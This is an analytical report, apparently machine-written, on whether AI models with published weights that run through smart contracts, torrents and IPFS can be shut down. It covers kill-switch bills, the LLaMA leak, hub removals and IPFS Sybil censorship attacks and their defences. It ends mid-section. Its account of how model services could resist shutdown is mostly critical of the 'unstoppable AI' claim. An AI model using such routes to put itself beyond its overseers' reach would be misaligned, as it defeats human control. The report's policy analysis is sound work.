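# AI models on decentralised storage and smart contracts: can they be shut down?

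## The claim and what shutdown means

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a set of files. The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. Running the model on a new input is called inference, and it needs a machine with enough memory and processing power. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Other models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights and anyone can download, copy, alter and run them without going back to the developer.

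Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare a blockchain to a bulletin board, a public log where people can post messages, called transactions, but nobody can remove them. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of the log, and the nodes that propose or approve new entries are called validators. A smart contract is a program stored on the log. Every validator runs it and checks the result, so no single operator can secretly change what it does. Users pay for each step of the computation, which Ethereum and similar chains measure in units called gas. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through smart contracts, typically by votes weighted by the number of tokens each member holds.

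The strong claim is that no company or government can switch a model off if its weights are public, its files are stored on a network that no one company runs, and smart contracts collect the payments and assign the work.

### A promise and a warning

The plainest version of the claim is in *Software That You Can't Shut Down* (2023), a post on the venture-capital blog AVC. It imagines an AI that is better than people at teaching children to read, and authorities who make it illegal. In the story, the ban fails provided the AI is written in a smart contract on a fully decentralised blockchain. The AI keeps running as long as someone is willing to maintain the nodes, and anyone with internet access can use it.

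DFINITY, the foundation that develops a blockchain called the Internet Computer, has made much the same idea a product goal. Its statement *A world first* sets out a plan to run large language models as contracts that are "tamperproof, unstoppable, and optionally autonomous", with a DAO in exclusive control if desired. The project's promotional text *Run AI models as real smart contracts* uses the same adjectives in the present tense, but acknowledges further down that contracts can so far run only small models, such as image classifiers.

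The warnings begin inside the field. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *IS DECENTRALIZED AI SAFER?*, mostly argue in favour of decentralised AI, but they grant that an "AI DAO" with no humans in the loop would be difficult to shut down. They then half withdraw the point, because it is not clear to them that anyone could shut down a human-level AI on ordinary centralised servers either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) puts the permanence of the underlying programs flatly: once deployed, smart contracts "cannot be recalled, not even by their authors". (That is true only where the authors kept no power to change or pause the contract.)

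Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the fullest version of the warning. They divide decentralised AI into six layers: model weights, training, compute, the software "harness" that turns a model into an agent, identity, and ownership. Each layer can range from centralised to decentralised. Their extreme case is an agent that runs in sealed hardware on a computing market open to anyone, holds its own cryptocurrency and follows contracts that nobody can change. They write that this combination amounts to "a system with no kill switch". The law can fail in two ways: through an accountability gap, where no identifiable person can be held responsible, or an incapacitation gap, where the system keeps running after the responsible person has gone to prison. Their boldest claim is that no layer has to be fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation in several layers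 is enough to produce a system that no single intervention can govern.

Both the promise and the warning use the word "autonomous", which Allen and colleagues show has two meanings here. An AI system has intelligence autonomy when it acts on its own perception and learning rather than on fixed rules. A smart contract has execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can still turn off the servers they run on. The strong claim is true only if the contract's execution autonomy extends to the model, which depends on where the model runs.

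### One request from start to finish

Eternal AI's *AI-Powered Ethereum* describes how Ethereum contracts could call language models, in enough detail to trace one request from start to finish.

A user, or another contract, sends a prompt and a fee to a smart contract called Decentralized Inference. The prompt includes the sender's account, a topic that links it to earlier exchanges, the question and, optionally, further context. A scheduling contract then randomly picks several machines from a register of those offering graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. To register a machine, its owner must put down a deposit in the project's own token, EAI.

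Another contract gives the chosen machines access to the model files, which are stored on networks such as Filecoin and Arweave. The models are familiar open ones, such as Llama, with their numbers rounded to save space. They are also adjusted so that the same input always gives the same output, which matters because other machines check the answer. The first machine to return a valid output collects the fee plus some newly issued tokens, and machines that cheat face a penalty. The answer goes back to the user, and a further contract adds it to the running context for the next question.

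The heavy computation always happens outside the blockchain because, as Allen and colleagues explain, every validator must repeat every transaction, which makes computation on the chain expensive. In Eternal AI's design, the contracts store the queue, the accounts and the pointers to files, while the model runs on a GPU in a building where someone pays for the electricity.

This is a serious problem for AVC's version of the promise. The blog's conclusion follows if the whole AI is inside the contract. But in a deployment like Eternal AI's, the chain's survival guarantees only that people can keep submitting prompts and fees. To get an answer, they also need a node that still holds the weights, a GPU owner willing to run them, a token worth earning, and a way to reach the contract.

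### Three things that "shut down" can mean

Public debate about kill switches is vague about what shutdown means. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want such switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Shutting down a decentralised model can mean at least three different things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

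Erasure is the strongest form of shutdown. It means that no usable copy of the weights is left anywhere. To prove it, an authority would have to account for every copy, including unlisted ones on private disks, and a single intact copy would disprove it. The claim that a published model can never be erased is therefore fairly easy to defend, but it is modest, because weights stored on a disk can't answer questions unless someone runs them.

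Service shutdown means that a particular deployment stops answering, whatever happens to the files. A service can be stopped if it has even one point of control, which is a part that it needs and that one or a few identifiable parties can switch off or refuse to provide. Anyone who claims that a service is unstoppable therefore has to show that no layer contains a point of control.

A single government order to one company can shut down a closed model's service without anyone deleting the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no means of checking nationality at that scale, and according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the result was a de facto global shutdown.

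Suppression is the weakest of the three and probably the most common. The model survives, and perhaps the service does too, but far fewer people can find it, afford it or lawfully use it. Because suppression is a matter of degree, proving it requires comparing users, prices or traffic before and after. Hu and Rong's main precedent is Tornado Cash, a set of contracts on Ethereum that hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling it. They cite it to show that punishing people does not stop code, and the contracts did stay in place. But the research they cite also found that sanctions cut the volume of transactions sharply because intermediaries complied. The sanctions therefore suppressed Tornado Cash, although they failed to erase it.

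Much of the case for unstoppable AI depends on treating the permanence of files and contracts, which is mostly real, as if it meant that nobody could interrupt the service.

### How the layers combine

Some elementary probability makes the gap visible. Suppose that a service needs several layers, all of them at once. Suppose that layer *i* has *nᵢ* substitutes, any one of which would do, and that each substitute survives an attempt at shutdown with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the rest. One substitute fails with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. All of them fail together with probability (1 − *pᵢ*) raised to the power *nᵢ*, and the layer survives in every other case. If the layers are also independent of each other, the whole service survives with probability

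P = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ]

where ∏ᵢ means that the terms for all the layers are multiplied together.

If twenty hosts store the weights and each independently has a 50% chance of surviving (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the chance that all twenty fail is 0.5 to the twentieth power, or about one in a million. Storage is therefore almost certain to survive. But if the service also depends on a single payment provider with the same 50% chance, and nothing else can fail, the chance that the whole service survives is 0.999999 × 0.5, or about one half. Another twenty hosts would make no noticeable difference, while a second, independent payment provider would raise the chance to about three quarters.

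With the same numbers, an attempt to erase the weights from these hosts succeeds about once in a million tries, while an attempt to stop the service succeeds half the time. The strong claim does not distinguish between erasing the weights and stopping the service.

Hu and Rong contend that partial decentralisation is enough. If a service needs five layers (storage, the chain, GPUs, payment and a route for users), and each layer has two independent substitutes, each with an even chance of surviving, then no layer has a single point of control, which is the condition they describe. Yet each layer survives with probability 0.75, and all five survive together with probability only 0.24. Ten substitutes in every layer would raise that figure above 99 per cent. Adding substitutes therefore helps, but the risk of failure also compounds across layers, so a few substitutes per layer give limited protection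 against an opponent who can attack every layer.

Hu and Rong partly answer this by pointing out that an agent on an ordinary cloud service can move to other machines under pressure, so options not yet in use also matter. That is fair, and it makes *n* larger in the formula, but it helps only if a person or program can make the move and pay for it. A running service also does not need all six of their layers. A finished model can answer questions without further training, so decentralised training does not help an existing model survive.

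The assumption most likely to be wrong is that hosts fail independently. If twenty hosts rent their machines from one cloud company, a single order to that company may take them all down. Hosts in twenty cities under the same law can all receive the same injunction. Validators that run the same client program share its bugs, and one faulty release can halt them together. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that takes out every host at once, storage survives with a probability of at most 0.9, however many hosts there are. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", so counting nodes is a poor substitute for asking who owns them, where they are and what they run. Dependence can occasionally help a model survive, for instance if a well-publicised takedown prompts strangers to put up new copies.

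Despite these complications, the whole service can never be more likely to survive than its weakest necessary layer, whether or not the layers fail independently.

### What emergency plans assume

Whether a model can be shut down matters to people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI because many emergency plans begin with someone turning the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, is one example. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu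 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November Lieu wanted the bill passed before the new Congress sits.

Shutting down even a closed model is harder than it sounds. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, observes that strong systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe incidents, but these depend on OpenAI controlling the machines. A developer that has published its weights has no such control over the copies that other people run. Even if it complied fully with a shutdown order and closed its own service, those copies would keep working.

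Scribner also describes a different kind of proposal. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. This kind of switch would act on the GPU layer, so in principle it would work no matter who held the weights. The countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips, and existing versions of it would need hardening against people determined to bypass it.

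## Copies on model hubs, torrents and private disks

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer may be unable to remove every copy, even if no blockchain is involved. Removal gets harder as more people keep a complete copy, and it is difficult to find out how many do.

### How weights spread

A developer normally publishes a model by uploading it to a hub, a website that stores model files and lets anyone download them. The main hub, Hugging Face, had more than 3 million models and 18 million users in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. A year earlier, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered about 2 million models. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, but it is still a single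 company that can stop people from downloading a model from the site if they don't already have a copy.

Even very large models get millions of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models. By 23 May 2026 it had recorded 37.8 million downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 24.8 million of DeepSeek-R1, 20.6 million of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and 11.7 million of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5.

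These statistics count every request to the address that serves a model's files as a download, so they don't show how many copies exist. A test program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year. Llama-3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so if all 20.6 million requests had fetched the whole model, Hugging Face would have sent out almost 17 million terabytes, which is hard to believe. The count also leaves out copies made elsewhere. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand of its own machines adds only one download, and downloads from other hubs aren't included. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public figures are less precise.

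A precise count hardly matters for erasure, though. If only one in ten thousand of the requests for DeepSeek-R1 left a complete copy on a disk that somebody still has, there would be about 2,500 copies, and no authority would have a list of where they are.

The copies also change as they spread. Users quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Pirate Face, a site that offers open models over the file-sharing system BitTorrent, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 56 gigabytes and a quantised version at 12. Users also fine-tune a model by training it further on new examples, or merge its weights with those of another model. Hu and Rong observe that such variants appear within days of a release and that no single entity can recall them once they are circulating.

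Lambert and Brand report that in February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69 per cent of new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face, and Meta's Llama for 11 per cent. Many adaptations are small files that record only the changes to the original model, so they cannot replace it if it is lost. A quantised model, by contrast, runs on its own and keeps most of the original's abilities, although nobody can recover the exact original weights from it. That loss matters to an archivist, but it makes little difference to a government trying to eliminate a dangerous ability, because the quantised model may still have it.

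### The LLaMA leak

BitTorrent can distribute a file without a central server. People who have the file send pieces of it to people who want it, and anyone who offers the complete file is called a seeder. Each torrent includes fingerprints of the file's contents, so a downloader's software can check that pieces from strangers are genuine. Deleting a web page that links to a torrent does not delete the seeders' copies, but if every seeder leaves, the link can no longer be used to get the file.

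On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. A week later, someone posted a torrent of the entire package on the message board 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. Users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents, and somebody had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

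One of the takedown notices is public. On 20 March Meta (2023), through an agent, made a copyright request for GitHub to remove a repository that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and every copy users had made of it, 403 repositories in all, but it had no power over the torrents. Eleven weeks later two US senators complained to Meta that the full model had appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

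The LLaMA leak is a weaker test of permanence than it looks. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download, which left little reason to look for the leaked files or pursue the people sharing them. The case shows that weights can survive a few months of takedown notices from a company, but not whether they would survive a government that kept trying to remove them for ten years.

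### When a publisher or a hub removes a model

Publishers sometimes change their minds. Pinokio, which makes software for running AI models, writes that there have been "plenty of cases" of this, though it does so while promoting a tool for copying models.

In one well-known case, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required toxicity test. Other people had already downloaded the largest version and soon put it back on Hugging Face under their own accounts, so the team could no longer recall the published weights. Only the 70-billion-parameter version, which the team had announced but not yet uploaded, never became public.

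Some volunteers copy models in case the originals are removed. One Hugging Face account, whose page is titled *backups*, holds duplicates of other publishers' models, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528. The account's owner has asked Hugging Face not to delete it. Duplicates on the same hub keep a model available if its publisher withdraws it, but not if the hub removes them.

Hugging Face's own removals have been inconsistent. In early October 2026 it took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which the uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. But a similar model from the same uploader was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face prohibits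 models designed for attacks, which is not quite the same as prohibiting models without safeguards, and it did not explain why it had removed this one and left others.

We can infer very little from this record about what a hub could achieve if it, or a government with power over it, were determined to remove a model. Finding every version would be hard. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that hubs struggle to identify models that break their rules. But Hugging Face left in place thousands of plainly labelled models that were not hard to find.

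Hugging Face can stop people from downloading a model by deleting the file, and so can anyone with the power to order Hugging Face to delete it. People who wanted the model would then have to find someone else who has a copy and is willing to share it. Optimists in the debate tend to overlook this. Gladstein (2026), arguing against restrictions on open weights in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, writes that "no one can stop you" from downloading a model from a website like Hugging Face. That is about right as a description of how easy downloading is today, but it doesn't account for the file being deleted.

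### Models that few people keep

The website Pirate Face promises torrents of open models that "can never be taken down". An illustration on its home page shows 1,240 people seeding a model. In September 2026 the models on its live list had between one and nine seeders each, and the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only one.

If each seeder has a 50% chance of surviving, as assumed earlier for storage hosts, a model with seven seeders would almost certainly stay available, but a model with one seeder would have only a 50% chance. Pirate Face's torrents can also draw on Hugging Face for as long as the model remains there, and people who hold a copy without seeding it could start if the original disappeared. But someone would have to notice, still have the files and be willing to share them. Pirate Face's promise of permanence is therefore weak for a model with one seeder, because it depends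 on that volunteer and on Hugging Face, the company it is meant to replace.

A newer project, LibreAGI, is a members-only site that coordinates torrents of models its organisers consider likely to vanish. Members earn four times the usual credit for seeding a model with only one live copy. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, examined the site's public catalogue at the end of November. It listed 33 models, 23 of them altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Together they totalled about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Park confirmed that the fingerprints in the catalogue matched the originals on Hugging Face. The catalogue also has enough information for someone else to rebuild the sharing network if the site closed, but it does not give the number of copies, so outsiders cannot tell how well protected any model is. All the originals were still on Hugging Face on 1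 December, so nobody had yet needed to rely on the scheme.

Park also states the basic risk that a model is lost if its uploader deletes it and nobody else has downloaded it. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and a great many of them must have few or no other copies. Release is probably irreversible for Llama and DeepSeek, the models people usually have in mind when they say it can't be undone. This is much less certain for a specialised fine-tune with a few dozen users, which can disappear without any government action.

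### What campaigns against file libraries achieved

The music, film and publishing industries have spent two decades trying to remove popular files from the internet. In 2006, Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, an index of torrents, but the site was back within days. A Swedish court convicted four men connected with the site in 2009. A second raid, in December 2014, kept it offline for about seven weeks.

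In November 2022, US authorities seized more than 200 domain names belonging to Z-Library, a collection of pirated books. Argentine police arrested two Russians whom US prosecutors had charged with running it. The library remained reachable through Tor, a network that hides where a server is, and returned to the ordinary web in February 2023.

Legal pressure slowed Sci-Hub, which offers pirated scientific papers, but did not shut it down. In 2017 the publisher Elsevier won $15 million in damages against it in a New York court, and Sci-Hub lost domain names but carried on under others. After publishers sued in India in December 2020, its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, largely stopped adding new papers while the case continued, so the collection stayed online but began to go out of date.

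All three campaigns failed to erase the material, though they may have reduced its use. There is good evidence on how blocking affects film and television piracy from Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block certain sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) compared users' behaviour before and after three rounds of blocking. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites or to services that get round blocks, and their use of legal services did not rise. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell among the affected users and their use of legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12 per cent. Results were similar for 19 sites blocked in 2013.

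The files survived, but fewer people used them when the authorities closed many routes at once. One hub deleting one model resembles the 2012 block, while an order covering all the large hubs would be closer to the 2014 block.

Models differ from films and papers in ways that mostly make suppression easier. A scientific paper takes up about a megabyte, so a volunteer can easily store thousands, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fills most of a one-terabyte disk. Models also go out of date quickly, and few people will store one for years after newer models have overtaken it. However, a person who loses access to one open model can often switch to another that is nearly as good. Suppressing a particular model may therefore be fairly easy, but making its capabilities unavailable would require acting against all its rivals too.

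### What developers cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was getting more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Papers that cite this work to show that release is irreversible, such as Hu and Rong's, tend to leave out the point about reduced access, which is the part relevant to suppression.

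Much of their list of 16 open technical problems therefore concerns what developers can do before release. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain dangerous material, train the model to resist later tampering, or give a small group access before publishing the weights. None of these methods is dependable yet. In attacks by outside testers, the best tamper-resistant models have held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

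Developers and hubs can still try to trace copies of a model after its release. Researchers have built methods for inferring from the weights alone which models descend from which. A hub could use these methods to find renamed or altered copies of a withdrawn model on its own servers, but it cannot run them on files on people's own disks.

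## Storing weights on IPFS

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a network on which anyone can publish a file and anyone else can download it from whoever has a copy. Juan Benet proposed it in 2014, and his company, Protocol Labs, built it. As with BitTorrent, users' computers pass the data directly to each other. Blockchain developers like IPFS because a large file would be far too expensive to put on the chain, but a smart contract can hold its short IPFS address.

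IPFS provides an address for a model's weights and a way to find them, but the file itself is stored on disks that particular people own or rent. If all of them delete it, the address can no longer be used to retrieve it.

### Addresses made from the data

When a user adds a file, the IPFS software cuts it into chunks and computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the data does. It then hashes these fingerprints together in a tree until a single hash remains at the top, which is the file's content identifier, or CID.

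A content identifier (CID) identifies the data itself, so any identical copy will do, and readers can check a download against it, as they can with a torrent. If a model's publisher disappears, someone who kept the files on a private disk can add them again with the same settings. The old address then works again, and nobody has to change the contracts that contain it. An ordinary web address, such as a link to a Hugging Face page, stops working when someone deletes the page, and model hubs offer no comparable way for others to restore it.

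A fine-tuned or quantised version of a model has a different CID from the original. The original weights also get a new CID if someone splits them into chunks of a different size. A contract that contains one CID therefore points to exactly one version.

### How a reader finds a copy

A CID contains no location, so anyone who wants a file needs an index that matches its CID to the people who have the file. IPFS divides this index among thousands of server nodes, which accept connections from the public internet. Every node has a random 256-bit identifier, and the software also turns each CID into a 256-bit number. The more leading bits the two numbers share, the closer the node is to the CID.

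A node that offers a file to others is a provider. Its software finds the 20 nodes closest to the CID and sends each a provider record, which links the CID to the provider. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues, 2024) describes how a reader's software retrieves the file. The software first queries the nodes it is already connected to, usually around 300. If none has the file, it searches the index, contacting nodes closer and closer to the CID until one returns a provider record. It then connects to the provider and downloads the file.

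The 20 nodes store provider records, which list who has the file, but they don't store the weights unless their owners separately decide to. A model can therefore have 20 valid records that all point to the same laptop. The records expire after 48 hours, so the provider's software renews them every 22 hours. If the laptop breaks, the last record expires within two days.

Provider records are public, so anybody can look up a CID and get the network addresses of its providers. Matter and Tran (2025), in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*, did this for 3,000 CIDs to locate the copies. An investigator would therefore find copies of a model more easily on IPFS than on private disks, although people can also keep a file without publishing a provider record.

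### What pinning a large model involves

A node that downloads a file keeps it and offers it to others, by default for 12, 24 or 48 hours depending on the software version. Popular files therefore gain extra copies when demand is high. A node keeps the file permanently only if its owner chooses to, as a post on the Internet Society blog explains. IPFS users call this pinning, and a file that nobody pins disappears once the temporary copies are gone.

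A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A committed volunteer can afford the disk space, but sending the model to other people is more of a burden. A provider who can upload 100 megabits per second needs about 11 hours to send one complete copy, and so can serve roughly two people a day. Twenty volunteers, each storing a full copy, could serve about forty people a day and would need 10 terabytes of disk space in total.

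Records in the index expire after two days, so a node has to keep renewing them. The model has about 1.9 million chunks at 256 kibibytes each, long the usual size, and every chunk has its own CID. Sridhar and colleagues measured an average of 16 seconds for one announcement. At that speed, a node that announced the chunks one after another would need almost a year.

Providers can get around this by announcing only the CID at the top of the tree, or by using a newer feature that announces many CIDs together. The *libp2p dht configuration guide* from ProbeLab, a group that measures such networks, calls that feature "effectively mandatory" for anyone with more than about a thousand CIDs. A large model can therefore be stored on IPFS, but somebody has to maintain the node as well as provide the storage.

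IPFS does not pay anyone to host files, so an obscure model depends on a few volunteers, as it does on BitTorrent. Even files that people have paid for can be hard to get. Many files on IPFS belong to non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are blockchain records of ownership, usually of an image or video. Retrieving these files often takes several attempts. Other networks try to solve the problem by having publishers pay for storage in advance.

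### Companies and settings in the middle

Publishers who don't want to run a node can pay a pinning company, such as Pinata or Filebase, to do it for them. The company can stop pinning the file because of a court order, a breach of its terms or an unpaid bill. If the publisher relied on that company alone, the model will soon be unavailable, however many nodes the network has.

Most people get files from IPFS through a gateway instead of running their own node. A gateway is an ordinary web server that fetches files from IPFS and sends them to a browser. Its operator can refuse to deliver a file. In March 2023, for example, the internet company Cloudflare disabled access to some pirated content on its gateway. A government can also block the gateway's web address.

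Spain did this during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. The government had acted against a voting app, whose makers used IPFS to get round its removal from Google's Play Store and other download sites. The authorities then blocked gateway.ipfs.io, a public gateway. According to Matter and Tran, the authorities did not try to block IPFS itself, so people with their own node could still get the files. Matter and Tran give no figures for how many people lost access, so the case is good evidence that a government will block a gateway but weak evidence of how well blocking works.

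Gateway operators also share denylists of CIDs that they refuse to serve. The best known, Bad Bits, covers files reported for copyright infringement, malware and other abuse. Kubo, the main IPFS program, can also apply denylists, but none is enabled by default, so they mostly affect gateway users. A publisher can evade a denylist by re-adding the same weights with a different chunk size, which produces a new CID. But the publisher must then get the new CID to every user, and a contract that nobody can change will still point to the blocked one.

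The software's maintainers also have some influence through its default settings. A new node has no connections, so Kubo contains a list of bootstrap nodes through which it can find others. Matter and Tran also found that Kubo queried a central index, cid.contact, by default. Node owners can change these settings, and the dependence on bootstrap nodes has become a little weaker. The October 2026 release of libp2p, the networking library that Kubo uses, added an option for a restarting node to try the nodes saved from its last session before the bootstrap nodes (libp2p, 2026). By default, it still tries the bootstrap nodes first and uses the saved ones as a fallback. A new node has no saved nodes, so it still needs to be given a first node to contact.

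### How much of IPFS runs in large clouds

Estimates of the number of server nodes vary widely. Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, mapped the network 360 times in April 2026 and found an average of 8,166 nodes they could reach and fully query. Matter and Tran combined two maps from July 2025 and got 16,107. ProbeLab's guide gives about 3,500, alongside more than half a million client nodes, which use the index but do not help to run it. Nodes come and go quickly, so a count over two days will be higher than one over a few minutes, and these figures don't show how fast the network is growing or shrinking.

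Estimates of who hosts the nodes also differed. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) reported nodes in 152 countries, with most nodes hosted outside large cloud companies such as Amazon. A year later, a different counting method put almost 80 per cent of the servers in the cloud, with three companies hosting 51.9 per cent. The method affects the result because home computers often change their network addresses. Adding up all the addresses seen over several weeks may count the same home computer many times, while a snapshot counts it at most once.

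The snapshot is the better guide to what would happen if the cloud companies acted tomorrow. More recent work supports the higher figure: Matter and Tran cite research from April 2025 that found more than 75 per cent of nodes with a few cloud providers. Ramirez and colleagues' list of hosts for 2026 includes Hetzner, Amazon, DigitalOcean, Vultr, Choopa, Contabo and OVH. (Vultr and Choopa belong to the same parent company, so counting brands can make the network look more diverse than it is.)

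Most files would stay in the index even if every cloud company removed its IPFS nodes at the same moment. Node identifiers are random, so the 20 nodes that hold a provider record are close to a random sample of all the servers. If 80 per cent of servers are in the cloud, the chance that all 20 are in the cloud is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1.2 per cent, so nearly 99 per cent of files would keep at least one record. Some of the surviving nodes would be home computers that soon went offline, and searches would be slow and unreliable for a time. But providers would announce their files again within a day, to whichever nodes were left.

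Those providers are the weaker part, because the calculation assumes they survive. A model whose three pinned copies are all on machines rented from Hetzner depends on Hetzner. Matter and Tran found that most of the files they studied had all their known copies in fewer than five separately run networks. Assessing how durable a particular model is on IPFS therefore requires looking up its providers and their hosts.

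### Hiding a file for a few dollars

Sridhar and colleagues found a way to make a file undiscoverable without touching any copy of it. An attacker runs fake nodes, called Sybils, whose identifiers are closer to the CID than any honest node's. Providers' software then sends its records to the Sybils, which discard them, and readers' software queries the Sybils, which return nothing.

The team tested this on the live network, using only files it had created. With 45 Sybils on a single rented machine, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. It took effect within seconds if the Sybils were in place before the file was first announced. For a file already on the network, about 30 per cent of searches failed immediately, and the rest failed over 48 hours as the honest nodes' records expired.

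The paper's introduction gives the cost of the attack as $4 of Amazon cloud time. The detailed evaluation gives $7.68 for the 48-hour wait and 16 cents for each hour after that, or about $1,400 for a year. Either amount is trivial for a company or a government. The cost does not rise with the number of providers, so adding hosts does not make the weights any safer from this attack.

The attack hides a file but does not delete it, so anyone who gets a provider's address some other way can still connect directly. A widely downloaded model also has a good chance of being on one of the 300 or so nodes that a user's software queries first. The test files were not widely downloaded, so the 99 per cent figure probably overstates the attack's effect on a popular model in its first weeks. It is a fairer estimate for a specialised model with a handful of providers.

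### The defence, and whether anyone uses it

The defence that Sridhar and colleagues propose begins by checking whether the nodes around a CID are suspiciously close to it. In a network of 8,166 honest nodes, about 16 should share at least 9 leading bits with any given CID, about 8 should share at least 10, and only one or so should share 13. If all of the 20 closest nodes share 13 or more, somebody has almost certainly put them there. The software measures the mismatch with a statistic called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

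D = Σₓ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

Here *x* is a number of shared leading bits, *q(x)* is the fraction of the 20 closest nodes that share exactly that many, and *p(x)* is the fraction expected in an honest network. *D* is zero when *q* and *p* match and grows as they diverge. With an alarm threshold of 0.94, the test missed 0.81 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm in 4.4 per cent of cases without an attack.

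After an alarm, the provider's software sends its record to every node in a region wide enough to contain about 20 honest ones, instead of only to the 20 closest nodes. In a network of 8,166 nodes, that region is about one four-hundredth of the address space. Readers' software searches the same region. The attacker can add Sybils there but cannot remove the honest nodes. In tests against 45 Sybils, this method raised the share of successful searches from 0.44 per cent to 100 per cent but required about nine times as many lookups.

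Sridhar and colleagues told Protocol Labs about the flaw in 2021 and expected the next release of the library to include the defence, but this does not seem to have happened. In December 2024 the reviewer who wrote the Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2024-3218* (2024) found no obvious fix and marked all versions as affected. In *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025) confirmed in May 2025 that Kubo still lacked the defence. Matter and Tran write that developers have mitigated Sybil attacks, but this is true only of an older attack that isolated individual nodes.

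The flaw was probably still open in late 2026. The documentation for libp2p's October 2026 release lists many options, but neither the detector nor the wider search is among them. This is not proof, because a developer could have added protection without giving it a visible option. ProbeLab's guide says that public networks rely on a filter that limits how many nodes from the same block of internet addresses a node will keep in its address book, but de Moura Netto and colleagues point out that this filter does not apply to searches.

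Deploying the original defence might not be enough anyway. De Moura Netto and colleagues designed an attack with fewer Sybils, typically 14 of the 20 closest nodes, spaced so that the detector raises no alarm. These Sybils also give false answers, which make readers' software stop searching too early. In a test with five files whose provider was running the defence, about half of searches failed by the end of the second day and about 80 per cent from the tenth day on. The readers' software lacked its half of the defence, but that half might not have helped much, since it also activates only when the detector raises an alarm.

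Their remedy drops the detector. Providers always send records to the whole region, and readers search along several separate paths so one group of Sybils cannot mislead every search. They report that the combination stops both attacks completely and has less overhead than the earlier defence. A long-term shutdown plan based on the flaw would be unreliable because a software update could close it, but the flaw is still a reason not to call IPFS uncensorable today.

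### Blocking by a hostile network

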